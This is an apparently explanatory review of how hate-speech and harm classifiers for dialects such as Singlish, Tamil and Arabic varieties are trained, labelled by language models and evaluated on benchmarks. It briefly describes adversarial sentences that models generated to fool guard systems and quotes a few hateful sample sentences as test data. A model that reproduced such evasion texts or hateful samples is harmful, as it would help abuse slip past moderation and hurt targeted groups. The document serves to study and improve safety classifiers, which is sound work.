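The classifier is a small network with 0.85 million parameters and a file size of 3.2 megabytes. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large converts each text into an embedding of 3,072 numbers, which the network turns into scores. Training adjusts the network but leaves the embedding model unchanged. One of the network's outputs, called heads, estimates whether the text is harmful at all. Six others cover hate, sexual content, self-harm, insults, violence and misconduct, and some of these distinguish two levels of severity.

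This design lets the developers retrain LionGuard 2 in under two minutes on an ordinary processor, so they can add new slang often. In a pilot on Singlish, they compared it with a fine-tuned version of Meta's LlamaGuard 3, which has eight billion parameters. LlamaGuard scored higher on the Singlish part of RabakBench, with an F1 of 89.8 against 85.8 for LionGuard 2, but it took 16 hours to train on a specialised chip. The main drawback of LionGuard 2 is that it depends on an OpenAI embedding model. If OpenAI changes that model, the developers may have to retrain and retest everything.

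Tan and colleagues trained the same network on different data sources to see which mattered. Local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, public English datasets alone gave 45.3, and the two together gave 81.5. Part of the 35-point gap may come from quantity, since there were about five times as many local comments as English texts if the amounts were similar to those in the final training set. They also tried several other public English datasets, including HateXplain, but dropped them after finding that some lowered F1 by as much as 30%.

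Machine-translated data made the classifier worse. A version trained only on Singlish had an F1 of 50.9 on the Tamil part of RabakBench. When the developers added Malay and Tamil translations of the same comments, F1 fell to 23.1, and scores on two other Tamil tests also fell. Training on the Tamil translations alone gave 21.2. Tan and colleagues report that translation into Malay also lowered results, but they give detailed figures only for Tamil tests. The final mixture of Singlish and English reached 66.5, which suggests that, with frozen multilingual embeddings, real English can improve results on Tamil more than badly translated Tamil does.

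LionGuard 2 scored 88.1 on the Singlish part of RabakBench, while the best commercial or open system it was compared with scored 69.6. This gap somewhat overstates its lead, because language models also labelled RabakBench and some of the same people worked on both. On a smaller but more independent test of 391 cases from native speakers, LionGuard 2 beat its closest competitor by 2.4 points in Chinese and 8.3 in Malay, but did only moderately well in Tamil.

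LionGuard 2 provides strong evidence for using real dialect text, but only weak evidence about rewriting, because none of the published scores isolates the effect of the 2,098 rewritten comments. A developer who can collect 20,000 local posts should probably do so before generating synthetic text, even without enough speakers to label the posts.

### When synthetic text helps

Synthetic text seems to help most when a developer has fewer than about 100 real labelled texts and can show the generator genuine examples in the target language.

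Pecher and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 ten real labelled texts in the prompt and had it write 200 texts for each label in 11 languages. They then trained smaller models on these texts and compared them with Llama as a classifier. In five low-resource languages, including Welsh and Telugu, the fine-tuned XLM-R was on average 13 percentage points more accurate than Llama. Up to about 100 texts, human-labelled texts were no better than synthetic ones. Beyond that, adding human-labelled texts kept improving the classifier, while adding synthetic ones did little. With 400 texts, the gap in low- and medium-resource languages was as much as 10 points.

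None of the tasks was harm classification, and the results varied a lot between tasks. The largest gains came from sorting requests to a virtual assistant into ten types. Sentiment and sarcasm each had two classes, as does deciding whether a text is harmful, but their results differed. On sentiment, XLM-R needed all 400 synthetic texts just to approach Llama's accuracy in the low-resource languages. On English sarcasm, the fine-tuned model's F1 was 12 points higher than Llama's. Sarcasm may be a better guide to veiled insults than sentiment is, because it depends on what a speaker means by ordinary words.

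Khullar and colleagues studied hate speech and tested their classifiers on real posts. They started with 450 harmless and 100 hateful posts, then added hateful posts from different sources. In Hindi, adding 350 translated posts, with American names and terms replaced by local ones, raised macro F1 from 84.5 to 86.0. Adding 50 real hateful posts instead raised it to 85.8. On these figures, each real post helped about as much as seven synthetic ones, although differences this small could easily be due to chance.

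In Vietnamese, adding translated posts lowered macro F1 every time, with or without local names. Posts generated by BLOOM left it almost unchanged. The researchers suggest that the quality of the name lists and BLOOM's greater exposure to Vietnamese explain the difference between the languages. Another possible reason for the weak results is that all the synthetic posts were hateful, so the classifiers could have learned to recognise translated text instead of hate.

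The translations lowered scores more on a second Hindi test, made up of code-mixed posts from a different source. Macro F1 was 50.8 without synthetic text, about 41 to 46 with translated posts, and 51 to 52 with BLOOM's posts. More training data of any kind tended to lower scores on this test, so translation wasn't the only cause. Language models and translation systems have improved greatly since 2023, so the absolute scores are out of date, but classifiers still need testing on posts from a different source.

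Piot, Pichel Campos and Parapar (*Bridging Gaps in Hate Speech Detection*, 2025) translated 82,233 labelled Spanish posts into European Portuguese and two varieties of Galician, one closer to Spanish and one closer to Portuguese. A multilingual BERT model trained on the Portuguese translations had a macro F1 of 75.0 on Portuguese, compared with 68.6 for the same model trained on the Spanish originals. For the variety of Galician closer to Portuguese, the scores were 73.3 and 66.1.

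The test posts were also translations, so this result is weaker support for translation than it seems. The classifier may have learned patterns specific to the translation system, which wouldn't help it with posts that people wrote in Portuguese or Galician. The researchers couldn't test it on such posts because they couldn't obtain a suitable dataset in either language. They also argue that the translations are useful because they preserve the main topics and emotional words of the originals, but a literal translation that no native speaker would write could preserve those too.

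A test on synthetic text can greatly overstate how well a classifier works on real posts. Brito and colleagues' classifier had a recall of 0.94 on synthetic Portuguese texts but only 0.17 on a set of real tweets, and 0.51 and 0.47 on two other collections of real posts. Style explains part of the drop. The synthetic texts often express prejudice in complete, formal sentences, for example by asking whether Muslims' "history of conflicts" makes it harder for them to gain acceptance, while tweets tend to be blunter. The labelling rules also differ. Only 124 tweets in the first set of tweets are labelled as attacks on a minority, so the classifier missed many insults that fell outside the definition of harm in its training data. Better synthetic text would not fix this unless it also followed the policy the classifier is meant to apply.

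### Uneven gains across targeted groups

A higher average score can hide much smaller gains for some of the groups a classifier is meant to protect. Casula and Tonelli trained classifiers on 1,000 real English posts, alone or with about 30,000 additional texts, and measured F1 for hate against seven kinds of target. The additional texts were copies of the real posts, versions with random word edits, or new posts generated by Llama 3.1 from a prompt that gave three examples and specified which group to write about.

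| Target | Real posts only | With copies | With word edits | With Llama's posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 0.635 | 0.652 | 0.687 | 0.678 |
| Race | 0.696 | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Origin | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.582 | 0.578 |
| Sexuality | 0.756 | 0.787 | 0.806 | 0.801 |
| Religion | 0.485 | 0.571 | 0.601 | 0.589 |
| Disability | 0.698 | 0.732 | 0.799 | 0.774 |
| Age | 0.545 | 0.555 | 0.589 | 0.620 |

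Llama's posts raised F1 by about 10 points for religion but only 4 for gender. Repeating the real posts raised F1 for religion by almost 9 points, so most of that gain didn't come from new content. Random edits, which replace words with synonyms or insert, swap and delete them, did better than every language model for every target except age. The differences between the last two columns are mostly smaller than the variation between training runs, so the edits may not really be better. But they are far cheaper, so they are worth trying before a developer pays for generated text.

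Word edits are risky in a dialect. There may be no list of synonyms for it, and a list for the standard language would replace dialect words with standard ones or with synonyms for the wrong meaning. Deleting a word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence. Without "illa" ("there isn't"), the harmless Tamil-English sentence about Muslims in the previous section would mean that there is a problem with being a Muslim, but it would still be labelled "harmless".

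Generating equal numbers of texts about each group doesn't guarantee that classifiers will perform equally well across groups. Brito and colleagues generated roughly 5,000 to 6,000 texts for each of nine groups and trained a separate classifier for each group. On real posts, macro recall, which averages recall over the classes, ranged from 0.54 for elderly people to 0.80 for religious groups. Those two figures were measured on 44 and 68 posts, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. A dialect project will usually have even fewer real posts about each group, so it may be able to detect only the largest failures.

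## Language models as annotators

Developers need labels for synthetic texts and for the thousands of real posts they can collect but have no speakers to read. A large language model can label both within hours. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM annotator. Its labels can be good enough to train a useful classifier, but testing a classifier on them is riskier.

### Labelling training data, labelling test data and moderating directly

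A language model can label a classifier's training data, label the test data used to measure the classifier's errors, or flag users' messages directly. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling, detection and auditing as separate stages of a moderation system.

The same mistake has different consequences depending on how the model is used. Suppose the model doesn't recognise the Singlish term "bbfa" as an insult. If the model labels training data, the classifier learns to miss the insult, but a test against native-speaker labels can still reveal the problem. If it labels test data, the test counts a miss as correct and a detection as a false positive, and the results don't show that the label was wrong. If it moderates directly, the insult stays up, though an audit by speakers could find the error.

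Running a large model on every post is also slow and expensive. Kath and colleagues say that platforms therefore tend to use large models only for cases that are difficult for smaller ones, such as sarcasm. Using a large model to label training data avoids most of the delay and expense, because it processes each training text once and a small classifier then handles the daily posts.

### From a written policy to a small classifier

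The developer starts by writing the policy into the prompt. The prompt for RabakBench, the Singaporean test set described earlier, defines six categories of harm, explains local slang and allows a text to belong to several categories. Many prompts are much less detailed. In one prompt used by Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, the model is to answer 1 if a comment is "Hate/Offensive/Sexism/Toxic/Political/COVID-related Hate Speech" and 2 if it is neutral. The prompt defines none of these terms, so two models could both follow it and still label the same rude joke differently.

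A few labelled examples show the model the boundary between what the policy allows and what it prohibits. Native speakers of the dialect should choose and label these examples, which, like seed texts, should not come from the audit sample.

Next, several models label every text, because a single model may be consistently too strict or too lenient. Kath and colleagues describe a study in which Flan-T5 and similar models labelled too few texts abusive, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat labelled too many. Models can differ widely even when given the same prompt and texts. Of 240,647 web texts, Gemma 2 labelled about 14,500 (6.0%) hateful and Llama 3.1 labelled about 460 (0.2%).

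The developer then combines the answers, usually by taking a vote or averaging the models' scores. The two methods can produce different labels. If four models give a text scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, the text is harmful under a rule that requires two scores above 0.5, but harmless under a rule that requires an average above 0.5, because the average is only 0.43.

A majority vote among models removes errors only if the models make them on different texts. If three models are each wrong on 20% of texts and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 10.4%. If they are all wrong on the same texts, the majority is still wrong on 20%. For models trained on much the same web text, with little of the dialect in it, the rate is probably between the two.

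A stricter option is to discard texts on which the models disagree, as Tan and colleagues did for LionGuard 2. They found that this worked better than majority voting, though it also removes ambiguous texts.

Finally, the developer trains a small classifier on the combined labels. This classifier can outperform the language models that supplied the labels. Kath and colleagues cite a project in which three language models voted on 48,330 labels for media bias. Classifiers trained on those labels outperformed the three models and came close to classifiers trained on experts' labels.

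### Four-model ensembles in four languages

Dang and colleagues tested the procedure on hate speech in English, German, Spanish and Vietnamese. Four open models labelled the 240,647 texts, mostly from web forums, in about 22 hours in total on one graphics card. Slightly over half of the texts were German and most of the rest were English. Only 6,655 were Vietnamese and none were Spanish.

The researchers combined the four models' probabilities in three ways. The first labelled a text hateful if at least two models classified it as hateful, and the second did so if the average probability of hate was higher than that of neutral. The third trained a small classifier, LightGBM, to predict human labels from the four models' probabilities, so it could learn how much weight to give each model. The researchers then trained two language models, the small Llama 3.2 1B and the larger Qwen2.5-14B, on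 the combined labels and tested both on 16 human-labelled datasets. The table gives macro F1 for different training labels.

| Model and test language | Human labels | Vote | LightGBM | Human and LightGBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B, English | 59.7 | 61.9 | 67.3 | 75.4 |
| Llama 1B, German | 42.7 | 54.3 | 64.4 | 57.8 |
| Llama 1B, Vietnamese | 59.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 66.1 |
| Llama 1B, Spanish | 46.5 | 35.2 | 48.1 | 47.4 |
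| Qwen 14B, English | 78.6 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen 14B, German | 77.0 | 69.9 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| Qwen 14B, Vietnamese | 76.0 | 70.9 | 75.9 | 77.5 |
| Qwen 14B, Spanish | 61.3 | 67.9 | 64.3 | 63.9 |

The synthetic labels helped the small model a great deal in English and German. On their own, they did slightly worse than human labels in Vietnamese, and in Spanish they lowered the model's score by 11 points when combined by vote and by almost 10 when averaged. For the larger model, Qwen, adding LightGBM's labels to the human ones raised the score over all 16 datasets by only 0.6 points and slightly lowered it in German. Qwen was also one of the four annotators, so it had less to learn from their labels.

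LightGBM did best overall for the small model, but it needed human labels from seven datasets totalling tens of thousands of texts. A developer with 300 native-speaker labels can't assume the same result. Voting and averaging need no human labels, but these were the methods that failed in Spanish, the language missing from the synthetic data. They could easily fail on a dialect that the training texts barely cover.

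In another experiment, the researchers added about 46,000 texts labelled by Qwen alone to the human labels and trained BERT, an older and smaller model. Its score rose from 74.6 to 83.1 in English but fell from 68.3 to 64.8 in German and from 72.2 to 71.0 in Vietnamese.

The English gain came almost entirely from one of the seven English datasets, AHSD, where macro F1 rose from 49.4 to 78.4. On the other six, macro F1 fell by 0.3 points on average. AHSD is the smaller of the two tweet collections that Sap and colleagues studied for bias against African American English. Qwen had labelled 65% of the added English texts hateful or offensive, so BERT may simply have learned to flag more English texts, which would raise its score on AHSD, where 83% of the test texts count as hateful.

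### How the Alt-Test works

Before relying on an LLM annotator, a developer needs to know whether it labels about as well as the people it would replace. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed the Alt-Test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It tests whether the model agrees with the other annotators at least as well as the person it would replace does. The test needs at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 texts.

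The test leaves out one annotator, j, and gives the model and j a score on each text. The score, S, is the share of the other annotators who chose the same label. Two proportions follow:

ρ(model) = share of texts on which S(model) ≥ S(j)

ρ(j) = share of texts on which S(j) ≥ S(model)

Ties count towards both. The model beats annotator j if ρ(model) is greater than ρ(j) − ε by more than chance would explain. The allowance ε reflects the fact that a model is cheaper than a person. The test statistic is

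t = (ρ(j) − ρ(model) − ε) / (s / √n)

where n is the number of texts and s is the standard deviation of the difference on each text. That difference is 1 if j is closer to the others, −1 if the model is closer and 0 for a tie. A strongly negative t favours the model.

Suppose Mei, Ravi and Siti label 50 texts and the test leaves out Mei. Ravi, Siti and the model label one joke "harmless" and Mei labels it "harmful", so the model scores 1 on that joke and Mei scores 0. Over all 50 texts, the model is closer to Ravi and Siti on five, Mei is closer on three, and they tie on 42. Ties count for both, so ρ(model) is 47/50, or 0.94, ρ(Mei) is 45/50, or 0.90, and s is 0.402. With ε at 0.15, t is about −3.3, so the model beats Mei comfortably. With ε at 0, t is only −0.7, which could easily be due to chance.

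The procedure then leaves out Ravi and Siti in turn and corrects for multiple comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. To rank several models, Calderon and colleagues average ρ(model) over the annotators and call the result the average advantage probability.

They suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, because replacing experts saves more money. That makes sense financially, but for a dialect with few qualified speakers, it applies the most lenient standard where a model is least likely to understand the texts.

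The test also favours models that agree with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels like these, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets a perfect average advantage probability. They acknowledge that in hate speech annotation, a single annotator from the targeted group is often the one who notices the offence, and they suggest giving such annotators more weight.

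### Current models on newer versions of the test

The Alt-Test requires the same people to label the whole set. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, alpha may fall by up to a tenth of the human disagreement, so if it is 0.50 among people, it may fall to 0.45 with the model included. In simulations with 100 texts, the test passed 88% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated annotators and fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones. The test needs more texts for yes-or-no labels than for labels with several options.

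Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 datasets. With the standard prompt, models passed in 35% of the model-dataset combinations, and none passed on Measuring Hate Speech. Giving each model its best prompt raised the figure to 47%. On DICES-350, a set of safety judgements about chatbot conversations, four models passed against all annotators together, but three of them failed against the Latinx annotators alone. A model can therefore pass against a mixed panel and still be a poor substitute for annotators from one group.

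The 20 datasets include images, audio and video as well as text, and the results depended more on the dataset than on the model or the prompt. Without testing a current model on a dialect, a developer therefore can't assume that it can replace annotators who speak it.

### How RabakBench got its labels

Chua and colleagues built the Singlish part of RabakBench from 1,341 texts. They took 1,048 from local web forums, some as written and some reworded as instructions to a chatbot. Language models wrote the other 293 to try to fool five existing guard systems, with one model repeatedly revising a sentence as another suggested improvements. The researchers kept sentences that a guard system misclassified, and a person removed those that made no sense or didn't fit local usage.

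Six trained Singlish speakers and six language models labelled the same 50 texts to determine which models to use as annotators. The models were compared by average advantage probability, using several measures of agreement because a text can belong to several categories. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were chosen. Cohen's kappa with the speakers' consensus was 0.72 for Gemini, 0.69 for o3-mini and 0.68 for Claude. These three models then labelled all 1,341 texts in each category, and their majority vote set the final label.

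To extend the set to Chinese, Malay and Tamil, language professionals prepared 20 example translations per language. GPT-4o mini translated the rest using these as a guide, and each translation kept the label of its Singlish original. This assumes that the translation was as harmful as the original, and that Tamil speakers, for example, would judge it the same way Singlish speakers would judge the original.

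### Guard-model scores on RabakBench

Chua and colleagues tested 13 guard systems. The table gives F1 for six of them.

| System | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 | 51.4 |
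| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 | 28.4 |

The other seven systems averaged between 21.5 and 69.5. WildGuard did nearly as well as the leaders in Singlish but missed almost everything in Tamil.

The ranking isn't entirely fair. The 293 adversarial texts targeted five systems, including LlamaGuard 3 and the OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft systems, so the test includes sentences selected because one of these systems got them wrong. The researchers also gave gpt-oss-safeguard RabakBench's own categories as its policy, while the other systems applied their developers' policies.

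High scores also do not show that a system can distinguish harmful from harmless Singlish. Because 76.6% of the texts are labelled harmful, flagging every text would give an F1 of about 87, higher than any of the 13 systems scored in any language. F1 on such a set mostly measures how much harmful text a system catches, and depends little on how often it flags harmless remarks.

### From 50 checked texts to 1,341 labels

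Labels like these might replace native speakers' judgements in a test, since the models matched speakers well on 50 texts and cost almost nothing to run on the rest. But agreement on 50 texts is enough only if those texts represent the others and include enough examples of rare harms, and if the models' mistakes differ from those of the classifiers under test.

If the kappas compare overall verdicts of harmful or harmless, and about three quarters of the 50 texts were harmful, a kappa of 0.70 corresponds to agreement on about 89% of texts. Fifty texts are a small sample, so the true figure for the rest could plausibly be anywhere from the high seventies to the mid-nineties. At 89%, a single model would mislabel almost 150 of the 1,341 texts. The vote should remove some of these errors, but choosing the best three of six models on the same 50 texts makes their agreement look slightly better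 than it is.

A model that agrees with speakers on ordinary forum comments may do worse on sentences written to confuse classifiers, or on next year's slang. Calderon and colleagues advise testing each domain separately. For RabakBench, that would mean one test each for the forum comments, the reworded texts and the adversarial texts.

The premise about rare harms is weaker. If three quarters of the 50 texts were harmful and spread evenly over six categories, each category would have six or seven examples. Real texts are spread less evenly, so some categories would have fewer, and RabakBench also divides four of the categories into two levels of severity.

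A model can pass the Alt-Test while missing every example of a rare category. Suppose three of the 50 texts are about self-harm, all the speakers recognise them, and the model labels every text "not self-harm". The model ties with each speaker on 47 texts and loses on three, so ρ is 0.94 for the model and 1 for the speaker. With ε at 0.15, t is about −2.7, and the model beats every speaker despite a false negative rate of 100%. Calderon and colleagues note that a model which always gives the most common label can pass in this way. They offer a version that gives rare labels more weight, but three texts are too few to be informative even when weighted. The remedy is to find more examples of the rare category and have speakers label them.

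### When training and test labels share annotators

The last premise, that the annotators and the classifier make different mistakes, is doubtful for any classifier built from a language model. It is most doubtful for LionGuard 2, because the same three models labelled both its training data and RabakBench's test data, using the same categories. LionGuard 2's F1 of 88.1 on the Singlish part of RabakBench therefore partly measures how well it learned to label text the way those models do.

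When LLM annotators share a habit, ranking classifiers by their labels can even put the worse one first. Suppose native speakers would call 700 of 1,000 texts harmful, and the LLM annotators call those 700 and 60 harmless jokes harmful. Two classifiers each catch 600 of the 700 harmful texts and wrongly flag 30 of the 240 harmless texts other than those jokes. Classifier A, trained on the annotators' labels, also flags all 60 jokes, while classifier B flags none of them.

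| | F1 against LLM labels | F1 against speakers' labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier A | 91.0 | 86.3 |
| Classifier B | 86.3 | 90.2 |

Classifier A looks better when measured against the LLM labels, with a false positive rate of 12.5%, but it is worse when measured against the speakers' labels, with a rate of 30%.

RabakBench's labelling instructions could produce this kind of error. They label the remark about the train track as suicidal thoughts, not frustration. All three models received those instructions, so a vote among them is unlikely to correct the label.

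A panel of speakers can also misread a text in the same way as the models. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect such errors, and the Alt-Test cannot detect them either.

Tan and colleagues can reasonably reply that LionGuard 2 still beat its closest competitor in Chinese and Malay on a separate set of 391 difficult cases, which native speakers helped build. It also did well in Singlish on SGHateCheck, a Singaporean counterpart to HateCheck whose labels come from the design of the test sentences rather than from the three models. Its F1 there was 98.8, compared with 89.6 for the next best system. In Tamil, however, it scored 64.5, while Microsoft's system scored 75.3. Using the same annotators for training and test data doesn't guarantee a high score either, since LionGuard 2 reached only 77.0 on its developers' own test set, which the same three models had labelled.

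These results make it unlikely that LionGuard 2's advantage is only an artefact of shared labels, but they don't show how large the advantage is. In the developers' comparison, its lead over the next best system in Singlish was 18.5 points on RabakBench and 9.2 on SGHateCheck, where its score of 98.8 left little room for a larger lead. The comparison left out gpt-oss-safeguard, which scored 81.7 on the Singlish part of RabakBench, so LionGuard 2's lead there over the best current system is probably closer to six points.

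The 391 cases are the best of this evidence because speakers, rather than language models, judged them. But the margins that Tan and colleagues highlight are in Chinese and Malay, not Singlish. The speakers were also looking for cases that would defeat a classifier, so error rates on these cases can't be treated as error rates on ordinary messages.

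## Composed, enriched and representative test sets

Even with perfect labels, a test set gives misleading error rates if its texts differ from the ones the classifier will screen. The classifier will look worse than it is on ordinary messages if the test is full of difficult cases, and better if it is full of obvious insults.

### Where test texts come from

| Type of test set | Source of the texts | False positive rate it can estimate | False negative rate it can estimate |
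| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Composed | People or language models write them for the test | For the kinds of harmless text the writers thought of | For the kinds of harm the writers thought of |
| Transformed | A program rewrites standard-language texts by grammatical rules | How much the rate changes when only the grammar changes | The same |
| Enriched | Developers search real posts for likely harm, with keywords or a classifier | For harmless posts that resemble harmful ones | For harmful posts that the search can find |
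| Representative | Developers draw real posts at random | For ordinary posts | For ordinary posts, but from very few harmful ones |

Some test sets mix these types. RabakBench, for instance, combines forum posts with sentences that language models wrote to fool guard systems.

Enriched test sets tend to overstate a classifier's false positive rate and understate its false negative rate. Suppose a developer collects Singlish posts that contain "bbfa" and other known insults. The harmless posts quote an insult or joke with it, so a classifier will flag them more often than harmless posts in general. The harmful posts all contain insults that the developer already knew, so a classifier trained with the same list will catch a larger share of them than of harmful posts in general.

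Few published test sets measure false positives in a dialect. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 27 safety benchmarks and found that 18 made no allowance for dialect or code-switching, and that only five systematically measured how often systems reject harmless text. One of the five, CSRT, tested filters that block text to which a language model assigns low probability. The filters blocked 97.9% of harmless code-switched queries. A test made up only of harmful queries would have counted such blocking as success. The review's scores involve some judgement. When a second reviewer rescored a sample of the benchmarks, only 51% of the scores matched exactly, and the reviewers then tightened their definitions.

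### How prevalence changes the result

As the first section showed, the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on prevalence. This share is called precision, and if p is the prevalence, then

precision = p × (1 − false negative rate) / [p × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − p) × false positive rate]

The table applies this to the invented classifier from the first section, which has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 20%. Each row assumes 10,000 texts.

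| Prevalence | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.16% | 13 | 499 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 24% |
| 76.6% | 6,128 | 117 | 98% | 88% |

RabakBench has the highest prevalence, and a random sample of Nigerian tweets, described below, has the lowest. The classifier's error rates are identical in all three rows, but a developer who measured 98% precision on the enriched set and expected the same in use would greatly overestimate the classifier's precision.

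When harmful posts are rare, a classifier also needs a false positive rate so low that most test sets are too small to measure it. At a prevalence of 0.16%, this classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless post in 780 if half of its flags are to be correct. A test set with 200 harmless texts can't distinguish that rate from one several times higher.

Developers can use the formula with error rates from one test set and the prevalence of another, but only if the harmful texts in both sets are about equally hard to recognise, and so are the harmless texts. Composed and enriched sets usually don't meet this condition.

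### HateCheck and SEAHateCheck

HateCheck is the best-known composed test set for hate speech. It consists of functional tests, each a group of short texts that checks one ability of a classifier. All the texts in a group have the same correct label, so each group measures one kind of error. For example, threats against minorities reveal false negatives, while counter-speech that quotes a hateful statement to condemn it reveals false positives. HateCheck's creators chose the abilities after reviewing research and interviewing staff of non-governmental organisations.

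*SEAHateCheck* adapts the method to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models translated 655 English templates into each language, and native speakers corrected or replaced the translations. A program then filled the gaps in the templates with the names of local groups. One of the Indonesian sentences is "Kita bakal terus serang lo Muslim sampe lu pergi" (roughly, "We'll keep attacking you Muslims until you leave"). Three native speakers per language checked 16,415 of the sentences. The researchers kept 13,579 on which all three agreed with the intended label and found nothing wrong with the wording.

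Among models without fine-tuning, OpenAI's o3 had the highest F1 in all four languages, from 80.2 in Thai to 89.0 in Indonesian. These models generally did well on direct threats and slurs, but they did worst on counter-speech and also had trouble with sentences that negate a hateful statement. Both weaknesses suggest that the models classify posts by their hateful words and not by what the writer says about them. Used for moderation, such a model would remove posts by people who object to abuse.

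Fine-tuning raised scores in some languages and lowered them in others. The score of Google's open model Gemma rose from 74.5 to 86.2 on the related Singlish test but fell from 77.0 to 65.0 in Mandarin. The training data for Singlish was English hate speech from elsewhere, including HateXplain, a dataset that LionGuard 2's developers had tried and rejected. If such data helps on the Singlish templates but not on comments from Singaporean forums, the templates are probably closer to standard English than the comments are. This evidence is weak because the two projects used different models.

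A poor score on a functional test is more informative than a good one, because a classifier that flags most counter-speech has a definite fault that its developers can fix, while one that passes every test may still miss slang that no template contains. *SEAHateCheck* reports that people in the region often mix languages to evade filters, but it has no tests designed for code-switching. Dropping the sentences on which speakers disagreed also makes the test easier.

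Averaging across the groups doesn't give an overall error rate either, because the number of sentences about a subject depends on how many templates the creators wrote and how many groups they inserted, not on how often people post such sentences.

### DIA-HARM and dialect made by rules

People rarely write the same message in both a dialect and the standard language, so when a classifier does worse on real dialect posts, it can be hard to tell whether the dialect or the subject matter caused the drop. Transforming the texts by rule avoids this problem because the two versions differ only in grammar.

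*DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) used a program called Multi-VALUE to rewrite English texts in 50 dialects, including Appalachian, Nigerian and Singaporean English. The program has 189 rules from an atlas in which linguists rate how common each grammatical feature is in each dialect. The more common a feature is, the more likely the program is to apply it. One rule turns "will join forces" into "finna join forces", as in African American English. Another turns "We need to do this" into "We are needing to do this".

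The texts are true and false claims about politics, health and other news, so the results concern disinformation, not hate speech. Nearly all the detectors trained only on standard English did slightly worse on dialect versions of human-written texts, with F1 falling by 1.4 to 3.6 points. In 33 of the 50 dialects, the main change was that they missed more false claims. When detectors were trained on the dialect versions instead, most of the stronger ones had about the same F1 or higher, but the average false positive rate over all detectors was 4.7 points higher than on standard English. A developer who looked only at F1 could easily miss that increase.

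Raising the threshold would not help much. In 81% of the false positives that the dialect versions caused, the detector's confidence was above 0.95.

The results for language models without fine-tuning are hard to trust. Lucas and colleagues report that Mistral-7B had an F1 of 78.3 on dialect texts and missed 99.3% of the false claims in dialect, two figures that can't both be true of the same test.

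Lucas and colleagues regard the measured losses as a lower bound, because real dialect also differs from standard English in vocabulary and style. This is plausible for harm classification, where slang matters. Grammatical rules would never turn "reserve" into "chope" or produce a new insult, so a test set made with such rules can't show how well a classifier handles either.

But some of the measured losses could also be too high, because rules can produce sentences that no speaker would write. One of the paper's examples reads "How can She in antivirus software develop malware to exploit vulnerabilities?" In earlier research, native speakers accepted more than 95% of Multi-VALUE's changes. Yet the human-written texts in *DIA-HARM* averaged only 0.20 out of 1 on an automatic measure of whether the features in a text belong to its dialect. The measure relies partly on a language model's judgement,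 so it may be inaccurate. A few native speakers should still read a sample of any transformed test set before a developer relies on it.

*Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, by Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, applies the approach to toxic language. It combines automatic transformations with human-assisted translation to test five language models on 60 language varieties. Human translators can add the local vocabulary that grammatical rules leave out, but the messages they translate still come from another variety.

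### ArabicDialectSafety

Zaghouani and colleagues released ArabicDialectSafety in August 2026. It contains 24,051 prompts in standard Arabic and in Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan Arabic. Annotators wrote all the prompts for the dataset, and 79.9% are harmful. The researchers used 70% for training and 20% for testing.

The best classifier was MARBERTv2, a model pre-trained on about a billion Arabic tweets, which reached a macro F1 of 0.95 after fine-tuning. A much simpler classifier that only counts words and short sequences of letters reached 0.93, so a prompt's wording is nearly enough to predict its label. This may be because people asked to write a harmful prompt choose openly harmful words. The same teams wrote both the training and test prompts, so a classifier could also benefit from learning their writing habits.

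Four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, given 14 examples but no fine-tuning, had a macro F1 of only 0.70 to 0.74. Their accuracy was 81% to 84%, but flagging every prompt would have achieved 80%.

MARBERTv2 made 64 false positives and 79 false negatives on the 4,810 test prompts. About 970 of those prompts were harmless, so its false positive rate was roughly 6.6% and its false negative rate 2.1%. If these rates held for traffic in which 1% of messages were harmful, only 13% of the messages it flagged would be harmful, despite its macro F1 of 0.95 on the test set.

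Some false positives can't appear in this test because the categories for fraud, bullying and hate speech contain only harmful prompts. A classifier that mistook all friendly teasing for bullying would score no lower in the bullying category, although dialect speakers have most reason to worry about this kind of mistake.

The gaps are larger within individual dialects. All the harmless Egyptian, Algerian and Palestinian prompts are in the adult-content category. In Algerian and Palestinian, that category contains no harmful prompts, so a classifier could get every label right by checking whether a prompt is about sex. (According to the paper's description, adult content has only harmful prompts, but its table of counts lists 1,342 harmless ones.) MARBERTv2's scores of 0.95 in Algerian and 0.97 in Palestinian are therefore weak evidence that it understands either dialect.

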